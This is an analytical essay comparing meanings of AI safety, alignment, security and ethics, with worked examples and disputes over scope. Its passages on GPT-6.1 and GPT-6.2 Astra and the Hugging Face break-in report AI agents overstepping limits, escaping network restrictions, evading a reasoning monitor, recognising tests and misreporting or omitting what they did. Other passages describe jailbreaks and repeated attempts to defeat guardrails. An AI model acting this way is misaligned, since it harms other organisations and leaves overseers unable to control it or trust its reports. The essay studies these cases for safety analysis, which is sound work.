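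Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, but her premises do not support this. Good brakes don't make a car safe by themselves, but the people who design them still work on car safety. A well-known survey of the field by Hendrycks and colleagues treats alignment as one of four safety problems, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). The other three are making systems withstand adversaries and unfamiliar situations, monitoring them, and protecting the wider setting in which they operate. Khlaaf worries that, in practice, developers can "abdicate safety" if they treat meeting the designers' intent as a safety measure. That worry applies to anyone who says that an aligned model is therefore safe, but it has less force against someone who says that alignment is one of several things a safe system needs.

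### Why alignment may still come first

Many alignment researchers can accept Khlaaf's conclusion. Jones calls alignment and capability together "likely necessary, but insufficient" for good outcomes. Someone still has to work out which intentions are good, deter reckless or malicious uses, and prepare society for the harm that isn't prevented. A system that meets Christiano's definition can also be unsafe, since it can try to do what its operator wants when the operator wants something terrible.

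Researchers can also reply, more ambitiously, that every other safeguard on a very capable system may depend on the system doing what its developers intended. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's doses gives the same protection whatever the chatbot is pursuing. An agent that can write software, find security flaws and work for hours unsupervised is different. Its developer may keep it on an isolated network, monitor it with another program and test it before release, but all three safeguards could fail if the agent starts working around them.

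As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of the three safeguards fails once in a hundred runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million runs. But if in one run in a thousand the agent departs from its instructions, looks for ways around its safeguards and is skilled enough to defeat all of them, they fail together at least that often. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, but making the agent less likely to depart from its instructions would.

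Recent events give this reply some support. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, designed to work offline, got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Removing internet access protects people without relying on the agent to follow a rule about using it, but it also rules out any work that needs the internet.

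Monitoring and testing may become less dependable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reviews OpenAI's test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves differently under test would also undermine risk assessments, by giving assessors misleading evidence about how likely a harm is.

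The reply is strongest for agents that can get around their controls, and weak for a program that calculates drug doses. Even for a capable agent, it supports only the claim that alignment is necessary for safety. An agent that faithfully follows a reckless operator might leave every safeguard alone and still injure people because the operator asked for something dangerous.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

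In September 2026, OpenAI decided against a release on the basis of safety in the intent sense. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long and difficult tasks with little human help, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Another reason she gave was how the model reported its work to users.

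In OpenAI's internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user for permission, used external tools when that could be unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had or had not done. But Mint reports that it had become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult.

That improvement was part of the difficulty. Someone who asks an agent to repair a faulty program wants it to keep trying when the first attempt fails, but also to ask before it changes her company's live customer database. Training an agent to persist can make it keep trying but also make it less likely to ask. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, according to Digital Trends, that it is still hard to balance staying within permitted limits with pushing through obstacles.

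The risk of harm was also a factor, since OpenAI objected to unsafe use of tools. But OpenAI's explanation centred on permission and honest reporting, which can be assessed without estimating how many people the model would injure. This is an advantage of the intent sense for general-purpose models, whose developers may not know how many users will ask about drug doses but can see in a single test whether an agent exceeded what the user had authorised.

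A good result on one such test can still mislead. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September, never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent of cases when run without its usual safeguards. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain.

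The intent sense also leaves open how reliable a model has to be. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but when reporting on its work, it more often left out obstacles it had met. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Since reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short, OpenAI must have decided that some decline there was tolerable. Somebody has to judge how many departures from intent are acceptable, as with levels of risk, and here OpenAI did so for its users.

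## Safety and security: accidents, attackers and misuse

Some people will try to break even a model that reliably does what its designers intended, and others will use it intact to hurt someone. Engineers have traditionally treated both as security problems and kept "safety" for accidents. AI researchers draw the line between safety and security in different places, so they differ on whether misuse is a safety problem.

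Many languages use one word for both safety and security, such as *Sicherheit* in German and *seguridad* in Spanish. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds the Chinese *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost*, and describes how the difference mattered in nuclear diplomacy. The United States could often share techniques for preventing nuclear accidents with other countries, but sharing how it guarded against thieves and saboteurs could expose weak points in its own systems, so its negotiators had to specify which of the two they meant. Qi and colleagues expect similar trouble over AI if one government proposes an agreement on "AI safety" that includes defence against attackers and another assumes that it covers only accidents.

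Engineers do not use the words "safety" and "security" consistently. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found that they overlapped and sometimes conflicted. In AI, governments add to the confusion because they often say "security" when they mean national security rather than the protection of an AI system against attack.

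### Accident or attack

One way to separate safety from security is by cause. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car that misreads the road in a sudden downpour has a safety problem, while one whose brakes are disabled by a hacker has a security problem, even if both failures lead to the same kind of crash.

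The paper uses an example from computer networks to show why the cause matters. Alice sends Bob a message with a drug dose and a time, 5 milligrams at 0800, over a noisy line.

1. Alice calculates a *checksum*, a short number that anyone can work out from the message. In a toy version, she adds up the digits and keeps the last digit of the total. Here 5 + 0 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 13, so the checksum is 3.
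2. She sends Bob the message and the checksum together.
3. Noise on the line turns the 5 into a 7. Bob adds up the digits he received, gets 15, and sees that the last digit is 5 when it should be 3. He asks Alice to send the message again.
4. On another day, Eve intercepts the message because she wants to hurt the patient. She changes the 5 to a 9, works out the new total of 17, and sends Bob the altered message with a checksum of 7. Bob's sum agrees, so he accepts the dose.

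Real networks use a better formula, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), but Eve can calculate that too. To stop her, Alice needs a *message authentication code* (MAC), which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. The checksum is *S* = CRC(*m*), while the authentication code is *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *m* is the message and *k* is the key. Eve can still change the dose, but without the key she cannot produce a code to match it. When Bob recalculates the code with his copy of the key, he finds the mismatch and rejects the message.

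The authentication code would also catch the noise, but defending against attackers doesn't prevent every accident. If Alice misreads the chart and types 50, the message will pass the authentication check because she sent it and nobody altered it, and the patient will get ten times the right dose.

*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of how different branches of engineering build systems that must not fail, describes a release system for certain weapons that required many independent secret codes. An analysis put the chance of an accidental authorisation below one in 2⁴²⁹, a number with 130 digits. But because of how the software compared the codes, one hardware fault, a single bit stuck at zero, would have made every comparison succeed. The calculation covered the chance of the right codes turning up by accident, but not the chance of a hardware fault.

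Classifying problems by cause helps people choose the right tools, but it requires knowing what somebody intended. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area, since ordinary users sometimes give a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. The cause can also stay unknown for a long time. If a hospital's chatbot gives a wrong dose, investigators may need weeks to find out whether somebody tampered with the drug database, and the hospital has to protect its other patients in the meantime.

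### Which way the harm runs

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, including people, nature and property, while security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. Khlaaf describes the outside agents or conditions that security deals with as "often" adversarial, so security also covers some that are not. The noise on Alice's line is a safety problem when classified by cause, because nobody caused it on purpose, but it looks more like a security problem under Khlaaf's definition because it damages the message from outside.

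Khlaaf uses the distinction to criticise AI researchers who borrow security methods to look for harm. She considers threat models, which help engineers protect a system from outsiders, a poor way to discover what a language model might do to other people. She makes the same point about *red teaming*, which in computer security means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which falls under safety by her definition.

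She would still keep threat models, but as part of a wider safety assessment. An assessor can list an attack as a hazard, along with worn parts and tired staff. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, part of its guidance on assuring robots and other autonomous systems, similarly asks engineers to consider attacks because they can create hazards. Some security specialists instead treat AI safety as part of AI security, according to Qi and colleagues. A company could cover the same dangers under either scheme, provided it assigned someone to think like an attacker.

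### What needs protecting

Qi and colleagues start from what people are trying to protect. Safety work protects the world outside the system, and security work protects the system itself from malicious outsiders. This is close to Khlaaf's position, but Qi and colleagues spell out what an attacker might damage, using the three traditional properties of computer security:

- A hospital loses **confidentiality**, the secrecy of its data, if an outsider gets a chatbot to repeat patient records from its training data.
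- **Integrity** has two parts. A system has integrity if it performs its intended function without unauthorised manipulation, and data have integrity if nobody alters them without authority. Someone who slips false examples into a model's training data attacks both.
- An attacker can take away **availability** by flooding a chatbot with requests that each take a long time to answer, so that the nurses get no reply.

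These definitions let a security researcher show that an attack works without first establishing who it would hurt. That avoids a lot of argument, since the same weakness might be harmless in a toy and lethal in an infusion pump.

Breaking one of the three properties can also lead to injury. An attacker who takes control of a car's steering compromises its integrity, and a pedestrian may die as a result. Qi and colleagues, citing a 1992 paper by Burns, McDermid and Dobson on how safety and security interact, class the breach under security and the injury under safety. They conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* points out that security also depends on safety, because a model that is too trusting is easier for an attacker to manipulate, even if that trust came from an innocent mistake in training.

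Safety and security sometimes conflict. A password on a hospital's drug records keeps strangers out, but it may also dangerously delay a doctor treating a bleeding patient. Making a model easier to inspect creates a similar conflict, because it helps both engineers and attackers find the model's mistakes more quickly.

### Why average failure rates mislead

Suppose that a chatbot's *guardrail*, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, fails once in 10,000 tries. Someone who makes one forbidden request has a 0.01 percent chance of getting an answer, which sounds reassuring. But someone who makes 10,000 independent tries gets through at least once with this probability:

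1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

The guardrail has a 99.99 percent chance of holding on any one try, but only about a 37 percent chance of holding 10,000 times in a row. A program that sends one request a second would make 10,000 tries in less than three hours. After 30,000 tries, the chance that the guardrail has failed at least once is about 95 percent.

Even these figures overstate the guardrail's protection, because they assume that the attacker learns nothing from her failures. A padlock with four dials has 10,000 combinations. A thief who guesses at random, without remembering what she has tried, has a 63 percent chance of opening it within 10,000 tries. If she works through the combinations in order, she is certain to open it by then, and needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks faintly at the right digit, she can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries.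 Her first guess has the same one-in-10,000 chance in all three cases. Attackers can get similar feedback from a chatbot, for example when a hesitant refusal shows that they are getting closer.

Rushby explains that a software design flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so the failure rate depends on how often users happen to produce those conditions. Engineers who quote a failure rate are therefore assuming something about the users. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the inputs. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the conditions leading to a one-in-a-million failure may be able to trigger it every time. A chatbot's output is usually partly random, so a particular jailbreak may work only occasionally, but the attacker can send it again or post it online for others to try.

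Qi and colleagues connect this to a difference in the mathematics. Let *L*(*x*) be the harm that results when somebody gives a model the input *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be how often ordinary users send that input. People who work on accidents usually try to reduce the average harm:

average harm = Σₓ *p*(*x*) × *L*(*x*)

People who work on attacks try to reduce the harm from the worst input that an attacker can send:

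worst-case harm = maxₓ *L*(*x*)

A rare input hardly affects the average, however bad it is, but it can determine the worst case by itself. A developer may therefore have to choose between a guardrail that does better on average and one that holds up better under attack, as in this invented example:

| Invented figures | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with ordinary users | 1 in 10,000 requests | 1 in 1,000 requests |
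| Success rate of the best attack | Every time | 1 in 100 tries |

Guardrail A is the better choice for a hospital ward where the staff don't want to trick the chatbot, but B is probably better on a public website. An attacker gets past A on the first try, but has about a 5 percent chance per account of getting past B if the operator suspends an account after five suspicious requests. Developers face this kind of choice in practice. Qi and colleagues report that training a model on examples of attacks (*adversarial training*) can make it more robust in the worst case but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

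Probability can still be useful for security. Rushby thinks engineers can measure security probabilistically if they count breaches as failures. A bank, for example, can count last year's burglaries, but that count predicts next year's only if the burglars keep the same habits, and a better lock or a new tool will change those habits. Qi and colleagues consider estimates from past data less useful against attackers for this reason.

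Thinking only about the worst case also causes problems. Security researchers often lose confidence in a defence once a single attack gets past it. Qi and colleagues object that training a model to refuse dangerous requests still reduces accidental harm, even though determined attackers can get round it.

Menon and Vidalis, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, note that safety engineers in the UK have to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", while cyber security has a very different system of regulation and risk assessment. A safety engineer can argue that another guard rail on a machine would cost far more than the injuries it would prevent. That argument is harder to make in security, because an attacker may respond to the decision by targeting whatever was left unprotected.

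### A jailbreak, a fraud and a theft

Three cases show where the different ways of separating safety from security agree and disagree. In the first, a user jailbreaks a chatbot. In the second, a fraudster asks a writing assistant for a thousand polite letters about unpaid invoices and sends them to companies that owe nothing. In the third, a thief copies a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run it.

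| | By cause | By direction | By what needs protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | Security | Security for the trick, safety for any harm from the answer | Security (integrity), and safety if harm follows |
| **Fraud with a model that works as built** | Security, if deliberate harm is enough | Safety | Safety |
| **Theft of weights** | Security | Security | Security (confidentiality) |

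A hostile jailbreak clearly involves security, but one without malice is harder to classify. Suppose the nurse whose chatbot covers only twelve drugs gets the dose of a thirteenth by telling it that she is writing a novel. She gets round the guardrail on purpose but means no harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* contrasts malicious attacks with unintended failures, and her case is neither. The definition of integrity that Qi and colleagues use is easier to apply, because her manipulation was unauthorised whatever her reasons.

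Researchers also disagree about whether jailbreaks matter when the answers are useless. Critics say that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is too naive to help anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, so its failure is itself a security failure, and that studying such failures now will help when more capable models can give more dangerous answers. This is a good reason to do the research, but it is less useful to a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first. A trick that makes a chatbot swear and one that makes it explain how to poison someone both break the guardrail's integrity, so the company still has to consider who could get hurt in order to rank them.

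The classification might also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law, a company that released a model without any guardrails could be liable for the harm it caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through its guardrails, a court might decide that the company did not cause the harm. They stress that this law is unsettled and that the industry has no agreed best practice for preventing such attacks. Still, a company has a reason to blame a harmful answer on an attack even when its guardrail was weak.

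The definitions disagree most about the fraud. The model writes good letters, as its designers intended, and nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything. The fraud is a safety problem under the definitions used by Khlaaf and by Qi and colleagues, because the system harms the outside world. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* assigns the deliberate misuse of chatbots to security because somebody intends the harm. But the paper's formal definition of security covers attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and the fraudster attacks none of these. The fraud does not quite fit the paper's definition of safety either, because that definition covers unintended harm and the fraudster intends it. The definition could cover the fraud if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer, but then a hacked car would count as a safety problem too.

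The tools for dealing with the fraud come from both fields. The developer can train the model to refuse plainly fraudulent requests, but a polite letter about an invoice looks the same whether or not anyone owes the money. It may work better to look for accounts that produce suspicious numbers of letters, a familiar task for security staff. Once the developer starts refusing or suspending fraudsters, they will look for ways round the restrictions, and the fraud then involves security in the narrower sense as well.

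All three approaches classify the theft of a model's weights as a security problem, but they disagree if an employee publishes the weights by mistake. A strict division by cause would make the leak a safety problem because nobody attacked the company, even though it has lost the same secret. Most engineers would send the leak to the security team, because people without permission now have the weights, which is a breach of confidentiality.

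In both cases, the people who hold the copy can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot suspend their accounts or see what they ask. If they use it for fraud, the harm to the victims counts as a safety problem under Khlaaf's definition, even though it began with a failure of security. A developer that assessed theft only as a loss of valuable property would overlook those victims.

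### Where official documents put misuse

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats malicious use as part of safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* quotes the report's aim of preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" and its definition of security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The fraudster's letters would then come under safety and the stolen weights under security. Khlaaf would classify them in roughly the same way, as would Qi and colleagues. The report's 2026 edition also counts malicious use among the risks it covers.

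*AI Safety vs. AI Security* traces this breadth to the field's early concern with very powerful systems, from which it matters little whether a catastrophe starts with a fault or a criminal. The paper accepts the broad usage for public discussion and high-level policy, but recommends the narrower terms when researchers and regulators have to choose a remedy, because testing a model in unusual weather and protecting it from thieves take different skills.

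Misunderstandings at that stage can leave a gap in the rules. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume this includes protection against attackers. Officials used to treating security separately then write rules that cover only accidents, and both groups think they have agreed.

Something similar happened with medical devices. Manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. The original rules were evidently not enough to make manufacturers look for hackers, though they arguably covered them, since a hacked insulin pump can kill a patient just as a faulty one can.

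### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The event is hard to classify by cause because the intruder was the product being tested.

The incident was an accident for OpenAI, because its system did something harmful that nobody at the company intended, but it was an attack for Hugging Face. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* places harm from misaligned objectives under safety, and an agent that breaks into another company to complete its task fits that description. Hugging Face still had to deal with an intruder that looked for weaknesses and used them, and its security staff would have had much the same work if the intruder had been a person.

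Whether the agents count as an adversary depends partly on whether software can search for weaknesses deliberately. Arguably it can, if it pursues a goal and changes its approach when something fails. NIST's definition mentions only people and their institutions, so the only candidate under it is OpenAI, which did not mean to attack anyone.

Khlaaf's division by direction of harm gives a clearer result once we specify which system we mean. The same incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its agents harmed their surroundings, and a security failure for Hugging Face, because its systems were harmed by their surroundings.

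If we classify the incident by what needed protecting, Hugging Face had a security failure, because an intruder gained access without permission. OpenAI's case is less clear. Qi and colleagues describe security as protection from malicious outsiders, and these agents started on the inside. The barriers around the test had a safety purpose, which was to protect everyone else from the agents, but people build such barriers using security methods, including passwords, isolated networks and monitoring.

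Average failure rates, which are usually used to assess accidents, are also a poor guide to whether these agents will escape. An agent that is working hard on a task can try thousands of approaches and learn from the ones that fail, so it might find a gap in its restrictions even if the chance of stumbling on one is tiny. OpenAI therefore has to test the barriers around its agents as if an attacker were inside them, even when nobody involved intends harm.

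## Safety and ethics: harms, wrongs and fairness

Safety engineers and security specialists both try to prevent harm. AI ethics researchers study harm too, but they also ask whether organisations treat people as they should, which an organisation can fail to do without harming anyone.

To *harm* someone is to leave her worse off. To *wrong* her is to break a duty to her, such as a duty to treat her fairly or to ask her permission. A man who secretly reads his flatmate's diary wrongs her, even if she never finds out and is no worse off. A tennis player who slips and breaks her partner's finger harms him without wronging him.

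### A triage tool, a set of drawings and an allergy

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which patients with chest pain see a doctor first. The tool learned from records in which doctors had often mistaken women's heart attacks for anxiety. Out of 500 men and 500 women having heart attacks, it sends 10 men and 50 women to the back of the queue, and some of them suffer lasting damage. The tool harms patients of both sexes. The hospital also wrongs the women, because it could have compared the error rates for men and women but instead gave women a service five times as likely to fail.

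In another invented case, an illustrator learns that a company copied thousands of her drawings to train an image generator. She keeps her clients and her income, and nobody could pick out her style in the generator's images. If she had a right to refuse, the company wronged her without harming her. Some people would deny that she had this right, perhaps because human artists also learn from drawings they haven't paid for. If her clients later use the generator instead of hiring her, she also loses income.

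The last case is a blameless accident. A dosing tool recommends the standard drug for an infection, at the right dose, and a pharmacist checks it. The patient has a severe allergy that no record mentioned and no routine test would have found, and she nearly dies. She is injured, but nobody broke a duty to her.

Whether each case counts against a system's safety depends on the definition:

| | Injury, property and environment | Designers' intent | Harm plus rights and justice |
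|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased triage** | Counts, for the injuries | Counts if the designers wanted equal accuracy | Counts, for the injuries and the unfairness |
| **Training without consent** | Does not count | Does not count, since the designers meant to do it | Counts if the illustrator had a right to refuse |
| **Blameless accident** | Counts | Does not count if the tool worked as intended | Counts |

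A case can count against a system without making it unsafe. If one patient in a million has such an allergy, the hospital and its patients may well accept the risk. The illustrator's drawings are still intact, so her case does not fit under "damage to property".

The engineers' definition covers the injuries from the triage tool but not their unfair distribution. If the hospital switched to a tool that missed heart attacks in 40 men and 40 women, the sexes would be treated alike, but the total missed would rise from 60 to 80. The old tool is better by the formula for expected harm, but the new one is better by a rule of equal error rates. A tool that missed 10 men and 10 women would be better on both counts, but the hospital may not have the data to build it.

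### How the meaning of "safety" widened

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. They later applied it to adults at work, to shunning and to messages sent online. Haslam calls this extension to new kinds of behaviour *horizontal* creep. Researchers also began to include milder behaviour, such as single acts, unintentional acts and acts against people with equal power, which is *vertical* creep.

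Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has crept in both directions. They measure the change from the engineers' definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They chose this baseline because many AI safety researchers borrow engineers' methods, industrial standards rely on the definition, and engineers broadly agree on it.

One horizontal extension covers systemic injustice, including discrimination and damage to democratic institutions. Fearnley and Habli cite the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which listed biased outputs and influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties". They also cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that called for a broad definition in a 2023 report. The report's list of harms includes accidents, misuse, damage to society and "upstream" harms from how people make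 AI, such as poor labour practices. The illustrator's complaint would fit best among the upstream harms. Fearnley and Habli claim that engineers treated injustice as secondary, not that they ignored it.

Existential risk also goes beyond this baseline. The term usually means the risk that AI will cause human extinction, though some writers include an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Fearnley and Habli argue that it is a new kind of harm because it covers the loss of human agency and of people's capacity to create value and meaning, as well as deaths, which engineers have always counted. There are also no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. People who want to exclude bias from AI safety but keep extinction at its centre therefore cannot appeal to the engineering tradition.

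Fearnley and Habli's result depends on their baseline. If they had started from the community that took the name "AI safety" around 2015, extinction would have been part of the original meaning and bias would have been the addition. They acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. Some of what they call creep may therefore be a difference between two fields that use the same word.

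Safety has also extended vertically, to less severe harms, mostly to mental and emotional wellbeing. Engineers already counted severe psychological damage, such as trauma, as harm. Researchers now also want to know whether a chatbot leaves its users anxious, lonely or dependent on it, and some propose a "mental health" benchmark. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Fearnley and Habli think that concern for vulnerable people drives much of this change, since a conversation that would barely affect most adults could seriously harm someone who is already depressed. Some of this creep may therefore only reflect better information about how severe a harm is. Psychological harm is still hard to regulate because current laws do not define it.

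### What the wider meaning gains and loses

Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the widening is progress, but they expect it to improve risk management. A team that looks for more kinds of harm is more likely to see how they interact. In the triage example, the overall error rate shows only that the tool misses 6 percent of heart attacks. A team that also looked for unfairness would compare men with women and find that women account for 50 of the 60 missed cases, so the hospital could prevent most of the injuries by reducing missed cases among women.

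They also expect better safety cases, because a developer can no longer leave "safe" undefined once people disagree about what it covers. The developer has to name the harms it considered and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and for whom. This benefit depends on somebody demanding the explanation. Otherwise, a company can use the ambiguity to call its model safe without specifying which harms it means.

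Confusion over what "safety" means has also caused quarrels within the field. Some researchers object that the word now covers too much, while others who work on safe and responsible AI do not want to be associated with effective altruism or other movements that stress extinction. Fearnley and Habli also warn that without some boundary between safety and ethics, it is harder to decide who is responsible for a problem and which tests it needs. If a single score combined injuries, fairness and politeness, a more polite model could score better while injuring more people. Fearnley and Habli fear that the word will stop being useful in practice if everything is a safety issue, and they ask researchers, companies and policymakers to state which meaning they are using.

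### The dispute over scope

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argue for the wide meaning in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They cite research showing that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and conclude that making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values. They also want a *sociotechnical* approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Lazar said at a 2024 workshop that this requires understanding incentives and power relations as well as deep technical work (Stanford HAI, 2024).

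Someone can accept the sociotechnical approach without accepting the wide definition of safety. Dobbe and other system safety researchers also study the organisation around a machine, and an engineer can do that purely to prevent injuries. Lazar and Nelson show that AI can threaten rights, but not that "safety" is the best name for protecting them. They may have had a practical reason for using the word, because they wrote when the UK was putting £100 million into a new AI taskforce and planning a summit on AI safety, and concerns that didn't count as safety risked being left out of both.

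The main argument against a broad definition of AI safety is that nobody can do so many jobs well. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, compares AI safety to the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, and asks readers to imagine making that agency responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions too. He also fears that political fights over the ethnicity of people in AI-generated images could damage work on preventing nuclear war and bioweapons. His comparison is a good reason to divide the work between different teams. But the triage tool would concern both an injury agency and a discrimination agency, and both might ask the hospital for better data on women.

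Fearnley and Habli group Albergotti with John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, but Tasioulas's view is more mixed. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) on the UK's AI Safety Summit, he says the governments' declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". He hopes this means the governments had recognised that the focus on existential risk was "unduly restrictive". The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration international agreement on AI safety is a good start* also welcomes the breadth, but criticises the declaration's list of values as unstructured. The declaration lists privacy separately from human rights, although privacy is a human right, and fairness separately from ethics, although ethics includes fairness.

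The Conversation's article also raises an objection to the wide meaning, which is that calling the whole subject "safety" can make regulation look like a set of technical problems for experts in industry and government, when the people affected should have a say. If the illustrator's complaint is treated as a safety issue, for instance, an assessor may look for an injury, find none and close the case without asking whether the company needed her permission.

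A broad declaration does not guarantee a broad programme either. Brent Mittelstadt, who also contributed to the Oxford comment, complained that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had effectively ignored a decade of research on AI ethics. He was criticising the event's focus, while Tasioulas was describing the declaration governments signed there.

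Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for many years, told Albergotti that he wants one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure that banks use AI to lend fairly. He suspects that bias researchers are broadening every term for work on preventing extinction to stop that work. He calls this a guess and offers no evidence in the article about their motives. Nelson replied that researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it. Both may be right, but about different people, because Yudkowsky's community and the teams Nelson describes worked largely apart. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) gives Nelson some support, finding that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson led, already treated discrimination and bias as safety issues.

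Some critics object to the focus on extinction. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru calls talk of existential risk a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI, and doubts the credibility of those who switch from praising the technology to warning about it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged people in 2023 to focus on the harm AI already does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". The investors' financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false, and many people without money in AI companies share the worry.

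### Does existential risk distract from present harm?

Yudkowsky and his critics accuse each other of crowding out important work, but only the critics' accusation has had much systematic scrutiny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs that accusation in two premises. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned about existential risk.

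1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm.

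Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think this was due more to ChatGPT than to fear of extinction. They accept that AI executives strongly influence policy, but point out that executives in other industries have long dominated policy too, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. They also concede that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harm, but they do not blame the lobbying on talk of extinction.

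Swoboda and colleagues offer less evidence about companies. They note that Google withdrew its image generator in 2024 after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, so the company evidently cared about an immediate problem. But Google was responding to public embarrassment, and the withdrawal is little evidence of what executives discuss with ministers. They also argue that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it could just as easily lead to more.

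They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. These examples show that politicians can deal with present harm while others talk about extinction, but not whether the same politicians would have done more without that talk.

The premise linking the four effects to distraction is also doubtful, because attention to one risk can increase attention to another. Critics could make a simpler argument, without the four effects, by showing that concern about extinction takes money or time that would otherwise have gone to work on present harm. Suppose a foundation gives $4 million to research on extinction. Work on bias loses money if the grant came from the foundation's programme on bias, but not if it came from a new donor who would otherwise have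 given nothing to AI.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms but do little about a superintelligent system. They find little support for the claim that attention to extinction distracts from present harms, partly because searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had held steady or grown. But both could have grown faster without the attention to extinction.

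*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the stronger charge that funding goes to governance systems that nobody can design until the dangerous AI exists. The break-in at Hugging Face has weakened this objection where the risk is losing control, because what OpenAI learned from it may help with more capable agents. The objection is still fair when applied to detailed plans for governing a superintelligence.

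### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

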